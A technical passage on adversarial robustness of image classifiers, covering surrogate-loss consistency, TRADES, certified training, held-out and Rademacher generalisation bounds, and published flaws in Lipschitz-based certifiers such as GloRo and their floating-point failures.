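Minimising a surrogate over a restricted class can fail to give the least adversarial error, even when some classifier in the class has zero adversarial error. In a second simulation, Awasthi and colleagues placed the positive examples on a vertical segment 0.109 to the right of the origin, running upwards, and the negative examples on one 0.109 to the left, running downwards. With ε = 0.1, a vertical boundary through the origin has zero adversarial error. Minimising a hinge loss over linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ = 1 gave a w about 78 degrees away from this solution, with an adversarial error between 7% and 8%.

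The target margin explains the result. The inputs lie within the unit disk and w has length 1, so no margin can exceed 1 and the hinge never reaches its flat piece. Minimising it therefore maximises the average margin, which favours a w that points along the segments because they are long and close together. A capped hinge with a suitable target just above 0.1 reached zero loss and zero adversarial error. An uncapped hinge with the same target would also have worked, because the vertical boundary gives every example a margin of 0.109. The remedy here is a target that the class can reach, as in the earlier discussion of scale.

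### Noisy and overlapping classes

Noise alone does not make the hinge fail. Frank considers what an optimal attacker who moves first does to the label probabilities. If they stay at least α away from 1/2 at every attacked input, then for the hinge her bound becomes

adversarial error − lowest adversarial error ≤ (1.31/α)·(worst-case hinge risk − lowest worst-case hinge risk).

In one of her examples, the inputs lie in two intervals at least 2ε apart, and the less likely label has a probability of 1/4 in each. Then α = 1/4, so if the hinge risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the adversarial error is within about 0.052 of its minimum. The factor grows without limit as α approaches zero, and α is zero in the counterexample.

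A weaker condition is enough for consistency without such a rate. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent for clean error, such as the hinge, is consistent for adversarial error exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. Essentially unique means that where two such classifiers disagree, any choice of labels leaves the adversarial error no higher. Equivalently, under some optimal attack, inputs whose two labels are equally likely have probability zero.

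For two equally frequent Gaussian classes on a line, with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the condition fails once the attack radius ε reaches 1. For ε below 1, an optimal attacker shifts each class towards the other by ε. At ε = 0.5, the means become −0.5 and 0.5, and the two labels are equally likely only at 0, so the hinge is consistent. At ε = 1, the attacked classes coincide and the labels are equally likely everywhere, so the hinge is not consistent from this radius on.

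Even a small radius does not guarantee that the best robust classifier is unique. The 2024 paper cites a distribution whose best clean classifier is unique but whose best robust classifier is not unique at any radius ε > 0. Nobody yet knows when uniqueness holds for well-behaved distributions in general, so nobody can check the condition for a collection of photographs.

### Splitting robust error in two

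Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, avoid the broken step by using a surrogate for clean error and a separate penalty for instability. Their method, TRADES, starts from an identity:

adversarial error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the probability that the classifier is right at x but wrong somewhere in B(x). In the earlier example with 100 images, it was between 20% and 35%.

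For clean error, the hinge is consistent. For boundary error, an upper bound is available: if the score changes sign between x and some x′ in B(x), the product f(x)·f(x′) is at most zero and its hinge loss is at least 1. Together, for any λ > 0,

adversarial error − lowest clean error ≤ (clean hinge risk − lowest clean hinge risk) + average of max over x′ in B(x) of max(0, 1 − f(x)·f(x′)/λ).

TRADES minimises the clean surrogate risk plus the last term. In the counterexample with λ = 1, a constant score of 1 gives an objective of 1 + 0 = 1. The oscillating scores give slightly more than 1 + 1 = 2, so the objective now separates the two classifiers clearly. The last term also penalises a constant score of 0.01, so it discourages scores near zero, much as a shifted loss does.

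The bound still does not make TRADES consistent, because it measures how far the adversarial error is above the lowest clean error instead of the lowest adversarial error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which these two minimums are far apart. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an adversary can always move an input into the next stripe, so its adversarial error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has clean and adversarial errors of 1/2.

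With the hinge and scores of size 1, the objective depends on λ as follows:

| Classifier | Adversarial error | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 1 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 1 | 1.89 |

At λ = 9, the classifier with twice the adversarial error has the lower objective. Zhang and colleagues designed λ to control the balance between accuracy and robustness, so minimising the objective gives the least adversarial error only if λ suits the data. They also prove that their bound is essentially the tightest that holds for all distributions and classifiers.

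### Loose certificates change the minimum

The consistency theorems assume the exact worst-case margin W. Certified training uses a lower bound C instead, which adds another source of mismatch that can arise even with clean labels and well-separated classes.

Minimising the certified hinge risk can select a classifier with a higher adversarial error than an available alternative. Suppose 80% of the inputs are positive and a training method can choose between two classifiers. The first has a worst-case margin of 1 on every input, but the verifier certifies a margin of only C = 0.3. Its adversarial error is zero and its certified hinge risk is 0.7. The second is constant and gives every input a score of 1. Its bounds are exact, so its certified hinge loss is 0 on the positive inputs and 2 on the rest, for a risk of 0.4. Minimising the certified hinge risk therefore selects the constant classifier,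 which has an adversarial error of 20%. Capping the hinge loss at 1 would change the risks to 0.7 and 0.2, so the constant classifier would still have the lower risk.

The possible damage depends on how loose the certificate is for the best robust classifier. Let f* have the lowest worst-case hinge risk in the class, and let f̂ have the lowest certified hinge risk. Since the hinge is nowhere steeper than 1, replacing W with C raises the risk of f* by at most the average of W − C. The certified risk of f̂ is no higher than that of f*, so

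worst-case hinge risk of f̂ ≤ worst-case hinge risk of f* + average of W − C for f*.

So if a verifier is tight on one network that is nearly the most robust in the class, it can be very loose on the others without causing harm. But if every accurate and robust network in the class is hard to certify, training will give up accuracy or robustness to get a network that is easier to certify.

The earlier CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 2/255 fit this explanation, since the mixtures with an adversarial loss gave lower certified error than interval bounds alone. The methods also differed in other ways, so looseness may not explain the whole difference.

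## When does a bound on certified risk also bound adversarial test risk?

A verifier can only measure certified error on inputs already collected, but an adversary will attack new ones. A guarantee about new inputs therefore combines two inequalities. The first bounds adversarial error using certified error, and the second bounds error on the population using error on a sample.

### The transfer argument

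Fix a classifier and a sound certificate, and let B be any number.

1. At every input, adversarial error ≤ certified error, because C ≤ W.
2. Averaging over the distribution preserves the inequality, so population adversarial risk ≤ population certified risk.
3. If population certified risk is at most B, population adversarial risk is therefore at most B.

However B was obtained, if it is valid with 99% probability over the draw of the data, it bounds adversarial risk with the same probability, because the first two steps are deterministic. For randomised smoothing, each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, so the bound becomes B + α.

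A bound on certified hinge risk also bounds adversarial test risk if the loss is at least 1 whenever C ≤ 0, because the expected loss is then at least the certified risk. The standard hinge max(0, 1 − C) meets this condition, but the version without a buffer does not.

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, use this argument for smoothed classifiers. Their robust loss equals the ordinary zero-one error if the vote is clear enough to certify the required radius, and 1 otherwise. They show that this loss is at least the adversarial loss at every input, take expectations, and apply a bound designed for ordinary losses. Yin and colleagues use the same argument for networks with one hidden layer, with a capped hinge on a margin from the semidefinite certificate. Both proofs apply the statistical bound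 to a computable loss instead of an intractable maximum over the perturbation set.

### What the bound leaves open

A large certified risk does not show that adversarial risk is large. A verifier that rejects every input is sound, and it gives every classifier a certified risk of 1. Only a successful attack can show that a classifier is vulnerable.

Attack error on the training sample cannot replace certified error in a generalisation bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. Suppose a theorem bounds population adversarial risk by the adversarial error on the training sample plus 0.10. An attack finds errors on 5% of the training inputs, but adversarial examples exist for 20% of them. The theorem then gives a bound of 0.30, while using the attack error would incorrectly give 0.15.

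Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) bound a risk of this kind in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*. They draw n random perturbations of each input and count an error if at least one fools the classifier. They prove that this risk never decreases as n grows and never exceeds the adversarial risk. However, it can stay far below the adversarial risk. For example, if the harmful perturbations of an input have a probability of one in a million, 100 draws will find one only about 0.01% of the time.

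Viallard and colleagues argue that their bounds are still informative about adversarial risk, because adversarial risk exceeds the risk under one random perturbation by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of randomly perturbed and worst-case inputs. Mustafa and colleagues object that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice, and conclude that the method gives no guarantee on population adversarial risk. This conclusion is correct if we have no upper limit on the distance.

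A small generalisation gap for certified error does not imply a small one for adversarial error either. The following figures are possible with a sound certificate:

| | Training sample | Population | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified error | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial error | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Certificate gap | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.23 |

Most inputs without a certificate are robust in the training sample, but nearly all are vulnerable in the population. The verifier fails to certify about the same fraction of inputs in both, so certified error hardly changes from sample to population, while adversarial error rises more than sixfold. The upper bound of 0.35 on population adversarial risk is still correct.

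The table also suggests what would limit the adversarial gap. Since population adversarial risk is at most population certified risk, subtracting the training adversarial error from both gives

adversarial generalisation gap ≤ certified generalisation gap + certificate gap on the training sample.

Here the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. A small certified gap therefore implies a small adversarial gap if the certificate is nearly exact on the training sample. Checking whether the certificate is nearly exact requires a strong attack or a complete verifier.

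### The guarantee from held-out data

Suppose a verifier fails to certify 4,000 of 10,000 held-out inputs. Adversarial error on the 10,000 inputs is at most 40%, and this bound needs no statistical argument. The population risk could be higher, because the inputs were sampled by chance. Hsu (2023) explains in *Some uses of the binomial distribution* that the number of errors on independent test examples follows a binomial distribution whose success probability is the population error rate.

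Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. For n independent test inputs and a classifier chosen without them, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population certified risk ≤ certified error on the test set + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.015. Population certified risk is therefore at most 41.5% with 99% confidence, and by the transfer argument so is population adversarial risk. The formula does not include the number of weights or how they were trained. With smoothing certificates that fail with probability at most 0.1%, the bound would be 41.6%.

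The exact binomial distribution gives a slightly tighter limit, just under 41.2%. The difference is larger when errors are rare. If the verifier certified all 10,000 inputs and every prediction was correct, Hoeffding's inequality would still give 1.5%, while the binomial calculation would give 0.05%. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) recommends reporting classification results with such a test set bound.

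An attack on the same inputs gives a lower limit. If the attack succeeds on 3,000 of them, population adversarial risk lies between 28.4% and 41.6% with 99% confidence. Splitting the permitted 1% chance of failure equally between the two limits widens the margin from 1.5 to 1.6 points.

With held-out data, it is simpler to bound the certified error directly than to bound the hinge risk first. Certified error on the test set is never larger than the average certified hinge loss there, and Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a known maximum, which the hinge lacks. The hinge is more useful for bounds computed from the training data, where it helps that a small change in the margin changes the loss only slightly.

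Such bounds are usually looser because they have to hold for a classifier fitted to the same data used to evaluate it. Their advantage is that they need no held-out data. Mustafa and colleagues emphasise this about their guarantee, and also that it can guide training. Langford likewise notes that bounds of this kind can sometimes motivate new learning algorithms. They can also help to explain learning, because they connect the generalisation gap to properties such as the size of the weights, whereas a test set only measures the error.

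Reusing a test set weakens its guarantee. If a researcher evaluates 1,000 classifiers and reports the best one, the bound must hold for all of them at once. Replacing δ with δ/1,000 achieves this and raises the last term only from 1.5 to 2.4 points. But this correction assumes that the researcher fixed all 1,000 classifiers before seeing any test results. If each result influences the design of the next classifier, the correction must also count the classifiers that other results would have led to. For a public test set that researchers have used for years, that number is unknown, so a guarantee from a fresh sample is easier to justify.

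### Conditions for the guarantee

For the 41.5% to describe a classifier in use, five conditions must hold:

- the certificate is sound for the arithmetic in which the classifier runs;
- the adversary's changes all lie in the perturbation set that the verifier checked;
- new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set;
- the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set;
- the classifier in use is the one that the verifier checked.

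No statistical argument can correct for a failure of any of these conditions, and most of these failures have published examples. Soundness failures have affected nearly a whole test set.

### Three flaws in a published certifier

GloRo, the training method with an extra class, comes from a 2021 paper by Klas Leino and colleagues. Its certificate relies on Lipschitz constants and is sound in theory, but *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the published code.

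One flaw in the code makes the Lipschitz constants too small. The code computes a constant for each pair of classes by multiplying the spectral norms of all layers except the last by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. It estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM and divides the result by its length to rescale it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to that length first. If the layer's weights are tiny, the length is much smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm is too low.

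To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and no special robustness. They then halved the weights in the second-to-last layer, doubled those in the last layer, and repeated this several times. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. But the code's estimate for the second-to-last layer collapses, and the last layer's contribution is too small to compensate.

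At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 MNIST test images. If the certificates had been sound, at most 158 images could have had adversarial errors, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. A held-out bound based on these certificates would have put adversarial risk at no more than 3.1% with 99% confidence, but adversarial error on the test set was at least 86.8%. A larger test set would have made this false bound look more precise.

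GloRo's code also mishandles ties. The extra class should receive the highest score that any competitor of the top class could reach under attack. To leave out the top class, the code excludes every class whose score equals the top score. When all scores are equal, no competitor remains, so the extra class scores minus infinity and the code certifies the input at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An adversary who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

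The remaining flaw comes from rounding. In a two-weight network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest values the number format can represent, the code computes Lipschitz constants of exactly zero and therefore certifies every output at every radius.

The flaws involving tiny weights are mainly a danger when someone else supplies the weights. A person could publish a network and advertise its certified accuracy, and anyone who checked it with the original code would get the same false figure. Running an attack on the certified images would reveal the problem.

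### Why power iteration can underestimate

Even without bugs, power iteration is unsuitable for a certificate because it can underestimate the spectral norm. Its estimate is the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ for one vector v, which is at most the spectral norm of M and approaches it as the iterations turn v towards the direction that M stretches most. If the iterations stop early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius is too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction, the estimate may never reach the norm.

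Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which Delattre and others introduced in 2023. It replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the result, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root n times undoes the squaring and leaves an upper bound on the spectral norm of M.

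Take a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Its spectral norm is 2. Starting power iteration from v = (1, 1) gives:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only the numbers on the right are safe to use at every step. Power iteration started from (0, 1) would return 1 at every step, which would double the certified radius. Small errors also multiply across layers. If the estimates for eight layers are each 2% too low, their product is 15% too low.

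The certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote comes with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program calculates with exact fractions, and where it shortens a number to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error. It accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On networks trained with GloRo's method, its certified accuracy was almost the same as that of the original code:

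| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Verified certifier | Original code | Time to bound the Lipschitz constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The Lipschitz constants are calculated once per network, and certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training, where an approximate constant does no harm, but recommend a verified certifier for the final check.

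### Rounding in the classifier itself

The Dafny proof applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that this difference can invalidate verifiers' guarantees. A Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the true radius, though, and that margin might be enough to absorb the rounding errors.

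*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on the three networks in the table. Murray found pairs of inputs that refute certificates from the verified certifier, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search for ordinary 8-bit images that refute a certificate found none, so the real-number proof was good enough in practice for these networks.

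It was not good enough for weights that an adversary had changed. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. With real numbers the two changes nearly cancel, and biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier treated the network as before. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the useful signal before the subtraction.

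The altered network still had a clean accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test predictions at a radius of 0.3. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. After similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. More of the certificates may be false, since the search can miss counterexamples.

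Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger constant would not solve this. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and requires the margin to exceed that constant times ε plus a bound on the rounding errors over the whole perturbation set. His certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements of the network before deployment recovered most of the loss. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

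The guarantee also depends on the machine. Floating-point addition can give different results in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ is 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a verifier may cover the full-precision output and still miss outputs that occur in deployment. It says practical verifiers will probably need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations. Murray's method assumes standard rounding rules, so it has to be checked against the hardware and software that will run the network.

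### Other perturbations, other data, other labels

A certificate covers any adversary whose perturbation set is contained in the one the verifier checked. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of size a can have an ℓ2 length of up to a·√3,072, or about 55a. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 36/255 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.65/255, which is less than one step on the usual pixel scale. It does not cover every change within the common ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

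The attack in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) makes large but visually subtle changes to an image, so that a certified classifier mislabels it and produces a certificate with a large radius. The certificate is valid because the wrong label is stable within that radius of the altered image. But the altered image lies outside the original image's perturbation set, so a bound on risk over that set does not apply to this attack.

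A change in the data can raise the certified risk even if every certificate remains sound. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested smoothed classifiers, including ones trained with MACER, on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption. Their certified robustness fell drastically on low-frequency corruptions. If an unknown source supplies 10% of the inputs in use, the held-out bound of 41.5% rises to 0.9 × 41.5% + 10%, or 47.4%, because every input from that source could be an error. If that source supplies all the inputs, the bound rises to 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

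The definition of adversarial risk also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout B(x). In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius so that people would read them as different digits. An automated method changed the human label for 37% of the images, and manual editing did so for 88%. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the manually altered ones.

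As certified, the network mostly kept its original answer, which was now wrong. At such a radius, a low adversarial risk can be undesirable, because a classifier can achieve it by ignoring changes to the input that change the correct answer. A smaller radius reduces this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues show that no simple choice of distance removes it. Constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task.

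Finally, the guarantee covers only the classifier that was certified. Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote, so an operator who runs the base network only once to save time has no certificate. For example, the base network could misclassify x and a tiny region around it but be right almost everywhere else. Noisy copies of x would almost never land in that region, so the vote at x would be correct with a large certified radius, but the base network would be wrong at x even without an adversary. Rounding the weights to save memory or retraining on new data also produces a different classifier, which needs its own certificates and held-out bound.

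## What do bounds that hold for a whole class of classifiers say?

The held-out bound in the previous section assumed that nobody used the test inputs to choose the classifier. The training examples break this assumption because training chooses a classifier that does well on them. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random, independently of one another. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all 10 training examples correctly, but there is a 62% chance that at least one does. Training would pick that one, and its training error would be zero although its population error is 50%.

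A guarantee computed from training data therefore has to hold simultaneously for every classifier that training could have chosen, which makes it a uniform convergence bound. For 1,000 candidates listed in advance, dividing δ by 1,000 is enough, as it was for a reused test set. A network's weights allow too many candidates for this, so the bounds below depend on how flexibly the class can fit data.

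### Random signs and margins

Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility by replacing labels with coin flips. Let σ₁, …, σₙ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a class H of functions and a sample z₁, …, zₙ,

Rad(H) = average over the signs of the largest value of (1/n)·Σ σᵢh(zᵢ) over h in H.

A class with one function has complexity zero, because the signs average to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample has complexity 1/2, because some function in it equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive.

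For a loss between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues use a standard theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

population risk ≤ training risk + 2·Rad(losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is only 0.022, so whether the bound is useful usually depends on the complexity. A complexity of 1/2 makes the bound vacuous. A converse result shows that, up to constant factors, the complexity is also a lower bound on the largest gap in the class, so a better proof cannot tighten the bound much if it must still cover the whole class.

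The next step is to get from the complexity of the losses to that of the margins. The zero-one error is unsuitable because it jumps at zero, so tiny differences in margins can produce every pattern of errors. The capped hinge with target margin γ, or ramp loss, avoids the jump:

φ(m) = min(1, max(0, 1 − m/γ)).

Since its slope is never steeper than 1/γ, a result called the contraction inequality gives Rad(losses) ≤ Rad(margins)/γ. The capped hinge is also at least the zero-one error and at most 1 for margins up to γ and 0 above it. Together these facts give the margin bound:

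population error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + (2/γ)·Rad(margins) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

A larger γ reduces the complexity term but makes more training examples count as failures. The theorem requires choosing γ before seeing the data, although one can try several values by dividing δ among them.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the theorem requires a loss with a known maximum, which the ordinary hinge lacks. Suppose one input in 100,000 has a margin of −1,000,000. Such inputs add about 10 to the population hinge risk, yet a training sample of 10,000 contains none of them 90% of the time. Capping the loss at 1 reduces their contribution to 0.00001. Another solution is to limit the scores so that no margin can fall below −b. A hinge with its target at 1 then never exceeds 1 + b, and one can divide the loss by 1 + b before applying the theorem.

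The margin bound requires the cap only for the loss on the population, so one can still train with the uncapped hinge. The uncapped hinge is never smaller than the capped hinge with the same target, so its average over the training sample can replace the first term in the bound.

### A certificate with a fixed Lipschitz constant

The margin bound extends most easily to certified error when every network in the class has the same Lipschitz limit L, fixed before training. The certified margin for an ℓ2 radius ε is then C = M − √2·L·ε, where M is the clean margin, so certification only changes the condition for an error from M ≤ 0 to M ≤ √2·L·ε.

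This shift does not affect the complexity. Subtracting the same constant c from every margin changes the sum Σ σᵢh(zᵢ) by −c·Σ σᵢ. That amount is the same for every function in the class, so it does not affect which one fits the signs best, and its average over the signs is zero. Therefore Rad(certified margins) = Rad(clean margins), and applying the capped hinge to C gives

population certified risk ≤ share of training examples with M ≤ √2·L·ε + γ, plus (2/γ)·Rad(clean margins) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

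The right-hand side also bounds population adversarial risk, by the transfer argument of the previous section. Only its first term, the fraction of training examples with margins up to a threshold, depends on ε. With L = 1 and γ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 at a radius of 36/255 and 0.6 at 72/255. If 35% of the training examples have margins up to 0.4 and 50% have margins up to 0.6, doubling the radius raises the bound by 15 percentage points.

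The exact worst-case margin W does not have this property. The amount by which the adversary reduces the margin, M − W, varies between inputs and between classifiers, so the class of worst-case margins can be more complex than the class of clean margins. A uniform bound can therefore be tighter for certified error than for adversarial error at the same radius, even though certified error is larger.

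### When training also determines the constant

If each network f has its own constant L(f), the shift is different for each network and no longer cancels. A class can now fit the signs partly through its shifts, by using a small L(f) when most signs are positive and a large one when most are negative. If L(f) lies between 0 and L_max, this adds at most

√2·ε·L_max·(average of |Σ σᵢ|)/(2n) ≤ ε·L_max/√(2n)

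to the complexity, because the sum of n random signs has an average size of at most √n. With 50,000 examples and ε = 36/255, the addition is 0.0004 for L_max = 1 and 0.045 for L_max = 100. The margin bound then multiplies it by 2/γ.

Another option is to divide each network's scores by its own Lipschitz constant. This changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii, and every network in the new class has a constant of at most 1, so the fixed-constant bound applies. But the margins shrink: for the ResNet-56 discussed earlier, the margin falls from 10.2 to at most about 0.1, half of what a radius of 36/255 requires.

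### Can one learn every Lipschitz classifier with a margin?

These bounds still need a value for Rad(clean margins). One could try using only the Lipschitz limit L, without any information about the architecture. Béthune and colleagues prove that this works as the amount of training data goes to infinity. For bounded inputs, a Lipschitz loss and a fixed L, the lowest training loss then converges to the lowest population loss. Networks without a Lipschitz limit have no such guarantee.

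One finite-sample result covers classifiers that answer only when the 1-Lipschitz score f(x) is at least m or at most −m, and otherwise abstain. It bounds the VC dimension of this class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the VC dimension is at most (3/m)^d. This is finite for any m > 0, so enough data guarantees learning, however large the network. At m = 0, the VC dimension is infinite.

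For images, however, nobody could collect "enough data". A 1-Lipschitz function can take the values m and −m at two points that are at least 2m apart, and the ball has room for at least (1/(2m))^d points with this spacing. With m = 0.1 and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 10²¹⁴⁷ points, which the class can label in every possible way. A better proof therefore could not remove the exponential dependence on dimension for this class. Béthune and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the architecture, but it is proportional to 2 to the power of the number of neurons, and they call it preliminary.

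Their experiments nevertheless show that the effective Lipschitz constant affects generalisation. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With a larger τ, which has the same effect as a larger L, the network needed more examples to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. With a small τ, it needed fewer examples, but accuracy stopped improving at a lower level.

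### Linear classifiers and the cost of dimension

Yin and colleagues calculated how much an adversary adds to the complexity of linear classifiers. They consider binary classification with an ℓ∞ adversary, and the class of all weight vectors with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The Lipschitz constant of the margin under ℓ∞ changes is ‖w‖₁, so training again determines the constant.

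The largest possible ‖w‖₁ in the class is W·d^(1/q), where d is the number of input coordinates and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary therefore adds at most

ε·W·d^(1/q)/√n

to the complexity. Yin and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant fraction of this amount and never below the clean complexity. The following values assume W = 1, ε = 0.1, 60,000 examples and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image:

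| Limit on the weights | Largest ‖w‖₁ | Added complexity, at most |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 28 | 0.011 |
| ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 | 784 | 0.32 |

The dependence on dimension disappears only with the ℓ1 limit on the weights. An ℓ2 limit gives little protection against an ℓ∞ adversary because changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8.

Using a certificate with a fixed constant does not avoid this penalty. With ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the constant would have to be set to ‖w‖₁ = 28 for every classifier, which subtracts 2.8 from every margin. The complexity would keep its clean value, but many more training examples would count as errors.

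Deep networks have the same problem. For networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r, Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times r·ε·√(d/n). The proof uses the fact that such networks include linear functions with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's clean bound, which also assumes a limit on a second norm of each layer, depends only logarithmically on dimension.

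To test the effect of dimension, Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at resolutions of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. They kept each image's ℓ2 norm the same at every resolution, and the adversarial generalisation gap grew with the number of pixels. But at a fixed ε, the adversary can move the larger images further in Euclidean distance, so the comparison also includes a stronger attack, in line with the theory.

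Adding an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network. The adversarial errors were exact for the linear classifiers but estimated with a projected gradient attack for the network. A smaller gap does not always mean a smaller test error, because a strong penalty can raise the training error.

### A theorem for a certified loss

The same paper proves the bound from the previous section for a capped hinge on the margin from the semidefinite certificate. The bound covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The original certificate reduces the margin by a separate amount for each pair of classes. To simplify the analysis, Yin and colleagues use one reduction for all pairs, which makes the certificate slightly looser.

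The theorem assumes independent training examples and four limits on the weights, chosen in advance:

- a limit on the spectral norm of each of the two layers;
- b₁, a limit on the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights;
- b₂, a limit on the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the output weight vectors, one per class.

Leaving out constants, the bound has the form

adversarial risk ≤ share of training examples with certified margin at most γ + (1/γ)·(clean complexity + ε·b₁·b₂/√n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

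Yin and colleagues state the result for adversarial risk, but their proof bounds the expected capped hinge loss on the certified margin. It therefore also bounds certified risk for their version of the certificate.

The reduction depends on the weights but not on the input, so its contribution to the complexity is again its largest value in the class divided by √n. That value depends on b₁, the limit on the first layer's ℓ1 norm, which controls how much an ℓ∞ adversary can affect the hidden units by changing all the input coordinates at once. If only the spectral norm were limited, b₁ could grow with the number of inputs and hidden units.

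A bound with no explicit dependence on dimension can still be very large if the norms are large. For example, if a first layer has 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 3,920. With b₁ = 3,920, ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000 examples, ε·b₁/√n is 1.6 before multiplying by b₂ and dividing by γ. The theorem is therefore most useful as a reason to penalise the ℓ1 norm, which is how Yin and colleagues present it.

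### Why the numbers are usually vacuous

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity as typically vacuous for networks with many more parameters than they need. The bound on clean risk by Bartlett and colleagues can be vacuous even for a single layer. For 50,000 inputs of Euclidean length 1 with 3,072 coordinates, and a layer whose norms are all 1, the complexity bound is about 11, but a bound on an error rate must be below 1 to be informative. Reducing the complexity bound to 1 would take about 14 million examples.

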